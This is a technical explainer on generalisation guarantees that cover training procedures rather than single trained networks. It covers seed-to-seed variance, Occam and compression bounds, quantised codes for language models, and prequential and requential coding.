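# Compression-based guarantees that hold across training runs rather than single models

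## What would a guarantee about a training process say?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a collection of examples whose correct outputs are known. A network that does well on these examples may still do badly on new ones. Generalisation theory, a part of machine learning, looks for mathematical limits on how badly it can do. For the networks in use today, those limits usually concern one finished set of weights.

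Training the same network again produces different weights, so a guarantee computed for the first trained network may not hold for the second. A training procedure consists of the architecture (the layout of the network), the source of the data, the optimiser (the rule that changes the weights) and the settings. Each run of the procedure produces one trained network. A guarantee about the procedure would have to cover networks from runs that nobody has carried out yet.

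### What differs from run to run

Some of the variation comes from the data, because a developer trains on a finite sample and another sample from the same source would have produced a different network. Even on one fixed sample, runs start from different random weights and go through the examples in a different order, usually in small batches with one weight update after each. Many procedures also make random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips, or switch off random parts of the network during training. All this randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator and is fixed by its starting number, the seed. Variation from the hardware is harder to control, because graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary, which changes the rounding errors.

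Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured these sources one at a time. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.22 for the low-level GPU library, which has no seed, and 0.26 for all the sources together. The effects are not additive because training amplifies almost any difference. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest step the computer's number format allows produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, later removed every other source of noise and perturbed one of two identical copies of a network partway through training.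 Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued.

A developer can sometimes make training repeatable by fixing the random seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, got the same network every time after fixing the seeds for initial weights, data order and image changes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reported identical predictions on ordinary processors, but some disagreement between runs on GPUs and similar accelerators. Software settings may account for the difference, since Summers and Dinneen could switch their GPU library to a deterministic mode, which reduced speed by about 15%. In any case, an exact repeat only reproduces the network the developer already has. If the developer then adds a few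 examples to the training set, and training is as unstable as the single-weight experiments suggest, the result is in effect a new random draw.

### Risk and the generalisation gap

Write w for a network's weights and ℓ(w, z) for its loss on an example z, for instance 1 if the network gives the wrong label and 0 if it gives the right one. The risk of the network is its expected loss on a fresh example Z from the distribution that the training data came from:

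R(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)]

With this choice of loss, risk is the error rate on new data. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the distribution is unknown. A developer can compute the training loss, which is the average over the n training examples S = (z₁, …, zₙ):

R̂(w, S) = (1/n) · [ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ)]

The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error, R(w) − R̂(w, S). If a network has 2% error on its training data and a theorem limits the gap to 5 percentage points, its risk is at most 7%. A bound on the risk is non-vacuous if it rules something out. With ten equally common classes, random guessing has 90% error, so a bound of 95% is useless because it doesn't show that the network is better than guessing.

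These definitions follow Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*. They note that if a network is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its mean training loss over all possible training sets equals its risk. But training chooses w using S. A flexible enough network can fit chance patterns in the sample, and its training loss is then lower than its risk. Every generalisation bound has to account for this.

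A bound on R(w) applies only to the distribution that the training data came from. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of blood oxygen, which is lower in people who live at high altitude. If a network were trained on records from sea level, the bound would not cover its errors in a mountain city, where the distribution would be different.

### Four forms of guarantee

A training procedure returns a random network W, even when the training set is fixed, because the result depends on the seed. The risk R(W) is therefore random too, and it can be bounded in several ways. Suppose that 99% of a procedure's runs give a network with 1% error, and the other 1% give a network with 50% error. The table shows the best guarantee of each form that could hold for this procedure.

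| Coverage | Statement | Smallest valid r in the example |
|---|---|---|
| This network | R(w) ≤ r for one given w | 1% or 50%, depending on w |
| The average run | E[R(W)] ≤ r | 1.49% |
| All but a fraction δ of runs | P(R(W) > r) ≤ δ | 1%, with δ = 1% |
| Every run | R(W) ≤ r whatever the seed | 50% |

If 99% of runs have 1% error and the other 1% have 50% error, the average is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.49%, which almost completely hides the bad runs. A procedure whose runs all had 1.49% error would have the same average but would be far safer for a hospital that trains one network and deploys it.

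The average error does put some limit on how many runs can have high error. Error rates cannot be negative, so the fraction of runs with error of at least t cannot exceed the average divided by t (Markov's inequality). An average of 1.49% therefore allows at most 2.98% of runs to reach 50% error. The limit is weak at lower thresholds. For example, up to 29.8% of runs might have an error of 5% or more. Converting a limit on the fraction of high-error runs into a limit on the average loses less information. If at most 1% of runs exceed 1% error, the average is at most 1.99%, even if those runs get everything wrong.

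A guarantee for every run implies the other three, but a single unusual seed can make it false. Classical theory often sought an even stronger guarantee, one that limits the gap for every network the architecture can express, however it was found. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe that requirement as too strict for networks with very many weights. For most purposes, the useful guarantee is the one that allows a stated fraction of exceptions.

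That example is artificial, and real procedures mostly produce less extreme results. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, on image classification and on forecasting of time series such as electricity data. They counted a run as an outlier if it fell outside the middle half of the results by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. Networks trained from random weights averaged 1.0 unusually bad outlier per hundred runs in image classification and 2.83 in forecasting. An outlier in this sense may be only slightly worse than the other runs. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, the hundred runs of one small image classifier averaged 91.19% accuracy and all lay within 1.18 points of each other. The spread was relatively larger for Autoformer, a forecasting network that they deliberately trained past its best point. Its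 average error was 0.51, and the worst run's error exceeded the best run's by 0.27. In image classification, Coakley and Gundersen found no reliable relation between a procedure's average accuracy and its spread, so a good average is poor evidence that the worst runs will be close to it.

Most generalisation bounds hold with a stated confidence, say 95%, over the draw of the training data, because an unlucky sample can mislead any method. This confidence is easy to confuse with the fraction of runs that turn out well. "With 95% confidence, the average run has risk below 3%" leaves room for bad runs on every training set. PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of bounds on randomly chosen networks, usually take that form. Single-draw versions instead concern one network drawn at random, with a failure probability that covers the draws of the data and the network together. Readers need to know which random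 choices the percentage refers to, and whether "the next run" means a new seed on the old data or a new sample as well.

### Theorem, certificate and run-level claim

Suppose somebody proves that, with 95% confidence over the training data S, every network w satisfies R(w) ≤ B(w, S), where B is a formula that a computer can evaluate. This theorem covers all networks at once, including those from future runs. To get a numerical bound from it, a developer has to evaluate B for a particular network w₁ and find, say, B(w₁, S) = 4%. That figure is a certificate for w₁ alone. A run-level claim is about the distribution of runs, for example "at most 2% of runs have risk above 5%".

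In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) build the separation into their method for small transformers (the type of network behind current language models). A program C computes a number from a network's weights, and a theorem shows that this number is a valid lower bound on performance for any weights. The theorem applies to a second network without a new proof, but the developer has to run C again to get that network's bound.

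An example from a neighbouring field shows how much the number can change. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each network once it passed 99.4% accuracy. They then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove for a given image that no tiny change to its pixels can alter the network's answer. Accuracy across the ten networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one setting of the allowed change, the verifier found proofs for an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

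The verifier had five minutes for each image, so a low share may mean that the proof was hard to find, not that the network was fragile. Ten networks is also a small sample. Neither limitation matters much here, because all ten were verified by the same method and one network's certificate was still a very poor guide to the next. The effect was milder on photographs of the Martian surface, where the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

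A developer might train a network from several seeds and keep only the one with the best certificate. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as one more setting to tune. This is a good objection to advertising a training method by its luckiest run, but a weaker one to using the network from that run, because the proofs for that network remain valid on the images they cover.

Turning the theorem into a claim about runs requires knowing how B(W, S) varies across them. If B(W, S) is at most 5% for at least 98% of runs, and the theorem's 95% confidence event has occurred, then at least 98% of runs have risk of at most 5%. The theorem links B to risk, but the premise about the 98% has to come from trying many runs or from an argument about the procedure.

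### Why ask about runs nobody has trained?

Developers need run-level claims only if they will retrain or change a network after certifying it, as they do with most products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this for medical devices in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers AI software that the manufacturer intends to modify after approval. According to slides from the FDA, the manufacturer's plan should describe the modifications, the protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The regulator in effect approves a way of producing software versions that do not exist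 yet, but it does not rely on prediction alone, because the plan must also state how the manufacturer will assess the modifications.

Safety evaluations raise the same difficulty. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning language models on new data five times for each combination of model and dataset, with a different seed each time. Harmfulness scores rose substantially above the original model's in every combination, but the scores varied with the seed. An evaluator who tested only one of the five runs would have correctly found that harmfulness increased, but might have misjudged by how much.

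Researchers who study the insides of networks have their own reason to want results that hold across training runs. They look for mechanisms, the computations that produce a network's behaviour, and for circuits, the sets of components that carry out those computations. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for studying how training shapes models, and observe that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single moment in its training. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares this to studying a population through a sample in other sciences, because researchers study particular models but want conclusions about models in general. Trott adds that they lack principles for generalizing from one to the other.

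Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, had framed the problem in terms of the "artifact" and the "procedure". Thousands of papers had reported findings about BERT, a language model from Google, and many relied on the single released set of weights. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more models, which differed in initial weights and data order. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the new ones, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a text. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, which partly explains why people had relied on one. Sellam and colleagues recommend summarising results by the average over seeds, but as the 99%/1% example shows, that average would not reveal a rare bad run.

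Two properties of trained networks, compressibility and shared mechanism, might support a claim about runs nobody has seen. If a network has a short description in a code fixed before anyone sees the training data, it has had little room to store accidents of the sample, and a theorem converts the number of bits into a limit on the generalisation gap. To cover future runs, one would also have to show that the training procedure keeps producing networks with short descriptions. According to the universality hypothesis, separately trained networks learn the same features and mechanisms. If so, an argument about how one network works might also apply to the next, but the mechanisms would have to match closely enough for the numbers in the argument to still hold for the new weights.

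## Why does a short description of a network bound its error?

Few networks have short descriptions. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so ten-bit descriptions can identify at most 1,024 networks, and a sample of a million examples is very unlikely to make any of them look much better than it is. Million-bit descriptions can identify vastly more networks, and some of those will fit the chance patterns in almost any sample. The Occam bound formalises this observation as a limit on the generalisation gap.

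### From one network to all networks

Start with a single network w that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and 1, and that the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the training loss is too low by ε or more:

P(R(w) − R̂(w, S) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

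Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a gap of at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 and n = 1.2 million, roughly the size of the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, this bound is 0.11 percentage points.

Training breaks the assumption because it chooses w after seeing S. We can fix this by making the inequality hold simultaneously for every network that training could return. By the union bound, the probability that the inequality fails for at least one network is at most the sum of the failure probabilities for each network. So we can set a separate limit on each network's failure probability, as long as the limits add up to at most δ. The limits can differ, and a code gives us a way to assign larger ones to networks with short descriptions.

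Suppose that a code assigns each network a string of L(w) bits, and that no string is the beginning of another. Such a code is prefix-free. Now toss a fair coin over and over and write down the results as bits. The sequence begins with the string for w with probability 2^(−L(w)). It cannot begin with the strings of two different networks, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. The probabilities therefore sum to at most 1, which is the Kraft inequality:

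Σ 2^(−L(w)) ≤ 1

If each network gets the allowance δ · 2^(−L(w)), the total is at most δ. Putting this allowance into Hoeffding's inequality in place of δ changes ln(1/δ) to L(w) ln 2 + ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every network that has a code then satisfies

R(w) ≤ R̂(w, S) + √[(L(w) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The prefix-free condition lengthens a description only slightly. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) shows that an L-bit description needs at most L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits in a prefix-free code, which adds about 34 bits to a description of 100,000 bits. Fixing the code before anyone sees the training data matters much more, because otherwise a developer could train a network and then assign it a one-bit string.

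Compression means something different in sample compression schemes, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. These schemes describe a predictor by the training examples needed to rebuild it. Lampert (2018), in *Statistical Machine Learning*, gives the error bound for these schemes, which depends on how many examples the scheme keeps.

### Two seeds and one δ

Take n = 1.2 million and δ = 0.05 again, and suppose the first seed gives a network with a 100,000-bit description. The numerator under the root is 69,315 + 3, so the gap is at most 17.0 percentage points. If the second seed gives a network that needs 200,000 bits, its gap is at most 24.0 points.

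The 95% confidence level contributes only the 3 in the numerator. Reducing δ from one in twenty to one in a million would widen the first gap by about a thousandth of a point. The number of bits matters much more. The limit on the gap reaches 100 points, where it is useless, at about 3.5 million bits, which is the size of a network with 108,000 weights stored at 32 bits each. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, has 61 million weights.

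Except for 5% of possible training samples, the inequality holds for every network trained on the same data, whatever the seed. A developer can therefore train a hundred networks from different seeds, compute a bound for each, and deploy the one with the lowest bound, still at 95% confidence. The developer has to compute each bound separately because the figure of 24 points depends on the network's code length, which is known only after training.

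Each retraining on a new sample, however, adds another chance that a bound fails. With ten new samples and δ = 0.05 for each, the chance that at least one bound fails could be up to 50%. Using δ = 0.005 for each restores 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, but loosens each bound as much as adding 3.3 bits to the network's description would.

### Codes from pruning, subspaces and quantisation

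To get a useful bound from the theorem, researchers had to find short codes for networks with very many weights. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) started from noise stability. If small disturbances inside a trained network hardly affect its output, a simpler network with nearly the same performance must exist, and the bound applies to that simpler network. The resulting bounds were still vacuous, even for handwritten digits.

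Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed networks with standard methods and counted the bits needed to describe the result. They first pruned the network, setting many weights to zero and recording the positions of the rest. Then they quantised it, rounding the remaining weights to a short list of shared values. With 16 values, each weight takes four bits. They also counted fewer bits when the network tolerated noise in its weights, because the description could then be less precise. LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 431,000 weights, kept 1.5% of them and had an effective size of 6.2 kilobytes, which gave a bound of 46% on its error.

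Zhou and colleagues reduced an ImageNet network to an effective 350 kilobytes and proved that its error was below 96.5%. This was the first non-vacuous bound for the task, but only barely, since random guessing among the 1,000 classes has 99.9% error. The network misclassified 35% of its training images, and the square-root formula above would have added 91 points, giving a bound of 126%. They got below 100% by using a different inequality, due to Catoni, which is tighter when the code is long compared with the data.

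Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the codes much shorter by restricting training itself. They wrote the weights as

w = w₀ + Pv

where w₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and v is a list of d numbers, with d far smaller than the number of weights. Training changes only v. Since a computer can regenerate w₀ and P from the seed, the description only has to contain v, which they rounded to a few levels and encoded so that common levels took fewer bits. Their best network for CIFAR-10 used 3,500 numbers and seven levels. That takes at most 3,500 × log₂ 7 ≈ 9,800 bits, plus about 200 to specify the levels and how often each occurs.

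The bound for this network was 58.2%, compared with 89.9% for the best earlier method. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 10,000 bits add about 26 points to the bound. Most of the rest is training error, because a network restricted to so few numbers is a worse classifier. The same trade-off limited progress on ImageNet, where the code shrank by 87% but the bound fell only from 96.5% to about 94%. A code of that size adds at most 33 points, so the compressed network must have misclassified well over half of its training images.

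These bounds are loose, but they do depend on what the network has learned. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, leaving nothing to learn except the sample itself, every bound rose to 100%. This is because a network that reproduces all the labels is a description of them, and almost no list of random labels has a description much shorter than the list, since there are far fewer short descriptions than possible lists. The real CIFAR-10 labels take up 20.3 kilobytes, and the best network in the study compressed them to 8.6 kilobytes, counting both the network and the corrections to its predictions.

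Lotfi and colleagues also ran their bound computation ten times. The bounds varied by ±0.5% on average for networks trained from scratch and by ±0.1% for networks adapted from a pretrained one, far less than Le and Cao's robustness certificates for handwritten digits. However, Lotfi and colleagues mention this only briefly, giving the average variation but not the worst case, and they do not say which random choices changed between repetitions. There is still reason to expect little variation, because the code stores 3,500 numbers at seven levels, which caps its length at about 10,000 bits whatever the seed. A bad run could therefore raise the bound only through its training error.

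This code uses the seed to regenerate w₀ and P, and Lotfi and colleagues treat the seed as known in advance. If a developer tries several seeds and wants one δ to cover them all, the description must also specify which seed produced the network. That takes 10 bits for a choice among 1,024 seeds and 32 bits for any 32-bit seed, which is negligible next to 10,000 bits.

A developer who only wants to certify a finished network would do much better with held-out data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 fresh labelled examples limit the difference between test error and risk to 1.2 points, or 2.2 points for a thousand networks at once if all of them were trained before anyone looked at the test results. Zhou and colleagues accept that bounds like theirs are usually very loose by comparison, and present them as evidence about why networks generalise. That explanation matters for future runs because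 a training procedure that forces every network into a short code gives a developer reason to expect the next network to do as well as the last, which a test score alone does not.

Some of the tightest published bounds are effectively test scores. A developer can use part of the training data to build the code and compute the bound on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues reached an error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 this way, but found that the bound was best with no further training on the second part. The network had then learned only from the first part, and the second served as a held-out test.

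### Which network does the bound cover?

Most of these numbers apply to the compressed network, which may not be the one in use. Lampert criticizes the theorem of Arora and colleagues for bounding the error of the compressed network but not the trained one. The bounds of Zhou and colleagues apply to a compressed network with random noise added to its weights. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether their bounds can be extended to uncompressed networks. The Occam bound also holds for the original network, but that network's description is far too long for the bound to be useful.

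There is no difficulty if the developer deploys the compressed version, as people often do with language models to save memory. Otherwise something has to connect the two. Whenever the original network gives a wrong answer, either the compressed network is also wrong or the two disagree, so

R(original) ≤ R(compressed) + P(the two networks disagree)

Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. If the networks disagreed on 3% of 10,000 new images, the true rate would be at most 4.2% with 95% confidence, and the developer could add that to the compressed network's bound. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops bounds of this kind, using a surrogate that is easier to certify than the network of interest. In more theoretical work, *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) adds a term for the difference between the two networks, and *Compression Implies Generalization*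 (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the 2018 bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network. The disagreement method requires a second measurement for every new seed, because each network has its own compressed version.

### Language models, one token at a time

Language models learn to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the derivation above does not apply to them directly. Whole documents could serve as the independent examples, but according to Finzi and colleagues, modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. A non-vacuous bound would then require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruins its performance.

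Finzi and colleagues instead bound a token-wise risk. At each position in the training text, they keep the preceding text fixed and take the expected loss on a next token redrawn from the data distribution, then average over all D positions. Bounding this risk gives a weaker guarantee than bounding the risk defined earlier, because the contexts still come from the training text, so the bound does not directly limit the loss on new documents.

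The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and has no upper limit. To create one, Finzi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of V tokens. For a model with N weights, quantised to b bits each, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

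token-wise risk ≤ R̂ + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (R̂_q − R̂)

C = (N/D) · b ln 2 + (1/D) · ln(|K|/δ)

The left side is the risk of the quantised model with mixed predictions. R̂ is the original model's training loss and R̂_q is the quantised model's, so the last term is the increase in training loss from quantisation. C is essentially the code length per training token. Σ measures how much the loss varies around its expected value under the model's own predictions, and √(2C) accounts for the mixing. |K| is the size of a fixed grid used to calculate Σ, and it hardly affects the result.

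Finzi and colleagues give a typical case with one weight for every 20 training tokens, which is about the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. With three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 0.1. The four added terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which total about 1.8. The training loss would be around 2 nats, giving a bound of about 3.8. This is almost double the training loss, but it is clearly non-vacuous because uniform guessing would score about 11.

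The bound was evaluated on Pythia, a family of public language models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, quantised to four bits per weight. As the models grew, the bound and the training loss fell together. The largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), stayed the same because the number of bits per weight and the ratio of weights to tokens were fixed. These terms are also the same for every seed of a given training procedure, so the bounds for two runs can differ only through the training loss, Σ and the damage from quantisation.

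That damage can be serious enough that knowing C in advance does not guarantee a useful certificate. Finzi and colleagues left the 12-billion-weight model out of their results because it failed to quantise properly. They suggest that a late drop in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) may have been responsible, since this was the only model taken from the end of its training.

Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, shorten the effective description by basing it on what a quantised model does. If two versions of the model have the same loss on every possible input, their probabilities can be pooled, which saves one bit when the two are equally likely. In six runs of a small four-layer language model with four-bit weights, pooling saved between 1,441 and 3,206 bits per model. Separately trained networks are unlikely to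 be pooled with each other, because their losses would have to match exactly on every input.

With 95% confidence, the bounds below, in bits per prediction, hold for all six runs at once. The columns differ in how coarsely the model rounds its activations, the intermediate values it computes.

| Seed | Bound with 4-bit activations | Bound with 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|
| 191 | 0.6017 | 0.6505 |
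| 193 | 0.5985 | 0.6572 |
| 197 | 0.6052 | 0.6224 |

The bounds with 4-bit activations differ by at most 0.007, while those with 8-bit activations differ by up to 0.035. Seed 197 has the worst bound in one column and the best in the other. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often a much worse bound would occur.

Quantised codes can also be very small when training changes only part of a model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studies models that grade text, and measures code length by running an ordinary file compressor on the quantised weights added to a shared base model. Long codes are harder to avoid for a complete model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues point out in *Requential Coding* (2026) that quantised codes grow with the number of weights, however little those weights have learned. At four bits per weight, a billion-weight model trained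 on a handful of examples would still need a code of four billion bits, although the seed, the training program and those examples would be enough to recreate it. *Requential Coding* obtains shorter codes by describing the training process instead.

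## Can the training run itself supply the short description?

A seed, a training program and the training data describe a network completely, but the description is usually very long. It has to include the data because the Occam bound requires a code fixed before anyone sees the data. Prequential coding shortens the description by compressing the data with the network as it trains. Requential coding trains the network on substitute data that take far fewer bits to describe.

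### Prequential coding

Imagine a sender who wants to transmit a training set to a receiver. They have agreed in advance on the initial network P₀, the update rule and a seed for any random choices. The sender encodes the first batch of examples, X₀, with the probabilities that P₀ assigns to possible batches, so that a batch with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. The receiver also has P₀ and can decode the batch. Both then train on it, which gives them the same network P₁, and they use P₁ for the next batch. After T batches the receiver has the whole training set and the trained network, from a message of length

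L_preq = Σ log₂(1/P_t(X_t)), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

Each term is the network's loss, in bits, on a batch it has not yet trained on. The code length is therefore the area under the loss curve, and a network that learns faster has a shorter code.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied this to image classifiers, assuming that the receiver already had the images and needed only the labels. The prequential code compressed CIFAR-10's labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300, using a network that reached 93% accuracy on test images. Storing the weights of a similarly accurate network at 32 bits each would take over 428 million bits.

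The 45,300-bit figure cannot go directly into the Occam bound, because the bound needs a code fixed before the data are drawn and this one relies on the training images. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the receiver the training and test images pooled together, so the description must also state which images were used for training. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, that alone takes about 39,000 bits. Working through their formula shows that these bits make the bound vacuous, meaning it allows an error on every test image, however short the rest of the description is.

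Their experiments are more informative. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes, seeds and other settings, and computed each network's regret, which is the prequential code length minus the final network's total loss on the same data. Regret correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.92. However, that correlation pools differences between settings with differences between seeds, so it does not show that regret can predict which of two networks that differ only in seed will generalise better.

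Language models have a more basic problem, because the code has to reproduce the training text itself. Write P\* for the true distribution of the data and H(X_t) for the entropy of a batch, the average number of bits it takes even with perfect knowledge of P\*. Then, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the expected length is

E[L_preq] = Σ H(X_t) + Σ E[KL(P\* ‖ P_t)]

KL(Q ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) over samples x from Q. It equals the average number of extra bits per sample needed to encode them with a code designed for P instead of Q. The second sum shrinks if the network learns faster, but the first grows with every batch even after learning has stopped. Suppose each token carries 4 unpredictable bits. Two billion tokens then take at least 8 billion bits, while a network with 100 million weights takes only 3.2 billion at full 32-bit precision.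 In the per-token bound, C would be at least 2.8, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 the term C ln V would be about 30 nats, compared with a score of 11 nats for uniform guessing.

An obvious repair is to subtract the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network, which leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this area as a rough estimate of what a network has learned, but explains why it is not rigorous. Both code lengths are only upper limits on the shortest possible ones, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on anything. The subtraction also doesn't produce a message from which anyone could decode the network.

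### Sending a typical sample

Prequential coding needs so many bits because the receiver must recover one particular batch. If any typical batch would do, the sender can use relative entropy coding instead. Suppose the sender wants to transmit a sample from a distribution Q, and the receiver knows only another distribution P. Both can use shared random numbers to generate the same numbered list of candidates from P. The sender goes through the list, accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to Q(x)/P(x), and transmits the number of the first one accepted. The receiver looks up that number and gets a sample from Q.

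For example, let Q be P restricted to a set of outcomes that has probability 1/8 under P. The sender needs eight candidates on average to find one in the set, so that candidate's number takes roughly 3 bits to send, and KL(Q ‖ P) is log₂ 8 = 3. If Q and P are identical, the first candidate is always acceptable and the message has a small constant length, even if each candidate is a batch of half a million tokens.

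This simple version can be wasteful when Q(x)/P(x) is very large for a few outcomes. Better acceptance rules need at most about KL + log₂(1 + KL) + 5 bits on average. Little further improvement is possible, because *Communication Complexity of Exact Sampling under Rényi Information* (2025) gives KL as a lower limit on the average message length for exact sampling.

### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues use relative entropy coding to choose a network's training data. They call the network they want to describe the student, P_t, and use a second network, the teacher Q_t, which normally trains on the real data. The encoder and decoder agree on the student's initial weights, the update rule, the number of steps, the batch size and a seed. Each step then goes as follows:

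1. The encoder and decoder use the seed and the current student to define the same numbered list of candidate batches, all drawn from the student.
2. The encoder compares the probabilities under teacher and student, and accepts one candidate in such a way that the accepted batch is distributed like a sample from the teacher.
3. The encoder sends the candidate's number, which takes about KL(Q_t ‖ P_t) bits.
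4. Both train the student on the accepted batch, so their copies stay identical. The encoder also trains the teacher on real data.

The decoder needs neither the teacher nor the real data, and the messages together are a complete code for the final student. Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected message lengths, added up along the run, come to at most

Σ [KL(Q_t ‖ P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t ‖ P_t)) + 5.21]

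The logarithm has a factor of 2 because the decoder isn't given the KL divergence in advance, so the encoder has to use a general-purpose code for whole numbers. With batches of more than 100,000 tokens, only the KL term matters.

The teacher has to be better than the student to improve it, but every difference between them adds bits to the code. Qiu and colleagues start both from the same weights, so the divergence is zero at first. They also average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise that would otherwise lengthen the code. Periodically, they reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until it recovers its earlier loss. The new teacher performs as well as the old one but is usually closer to the student. Retraining the teacher adds nothing to the code because the student is paused.

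Nobody has run the encoder at this scale, because it would have to examine about 2^KL candidates per batch. A code of 100 million bits spread over 3,800 batches takes about 26,000 bits per batch, so the encoder would need about 2^26,000 candidates for each one. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution, and add up the estimated divergences. This total is enough for a generalisation bound, which requires only that a short code exist.

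### Code lengths and bounds for language models

The main comparison used networks with about 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens. The three datasets were web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and small images presented pixel by pixel. On all three, the requential code used less than 4 bits per weight, clearly less for characters and images, while the prequential code was longer than the full 32-bit weights. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code.

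Larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. Qiu and colleagues took the smallest network's final loss as the target and measured how many bits larger networks had used when they reached it. The code became shorter as the number of weights grew roughly a hundredfold, and fell well below one bit per weight. This is partly because a larger network also does more computation during decoding, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller networks might compress further with the same amount of computation. One stream of messages could also rebuild an ensemble of eight students that started from different random weights, and their averaged predictions reached a given loss with fewer bits than a single student needed.

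These code lengths can replace the quantised ones in the per-token bound. With 20 training tokens per weight, a 4-bit code gives the same C at every network size. The requential code uses fewer bits per weight as networks grow, so the bound's complexity terms shrink. For the character-level text, these terms had fallen to 0.26 nats at 247 million weights. A 4-bit code would add at least 1.16 nats in the same setting, even if rounding the weights did not make the network worse. On the other two datasets, the number of bits per weight followed a power law over the five largest networks. If that trend continued indefinitely, the certified gap would approach zero, but the largest networks tested had only about a billion weights.

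The bound applies to the student, which the code reproduces exactly. The code captures the teacher only approximately, so a developer who deploys a normally trained network still has to measure how often it disagrees with its student. *Requential Coding* points out that developers increasingly train language models on the outputs of other models. Such a model could be the student if its developer followed the procedure from the beginning.

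Qiu and colleagues also trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass through the data the complexity terms rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound was lowest at that point. They interpret this as a prediction of overfitting, which is plausible, but a rising upper bound doesn't prove that the risk is rising. The code length can only grow as training continues, because it still includes bits for information that the network has since lost.

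### How predictable is the code length?

The sum of divergences limits the code's expected length, but the Occam bound uses its actual length. The two can differ because the index of the accepted candidate is partly random. Qiu and colleagues show in an appendix that the difference is small.

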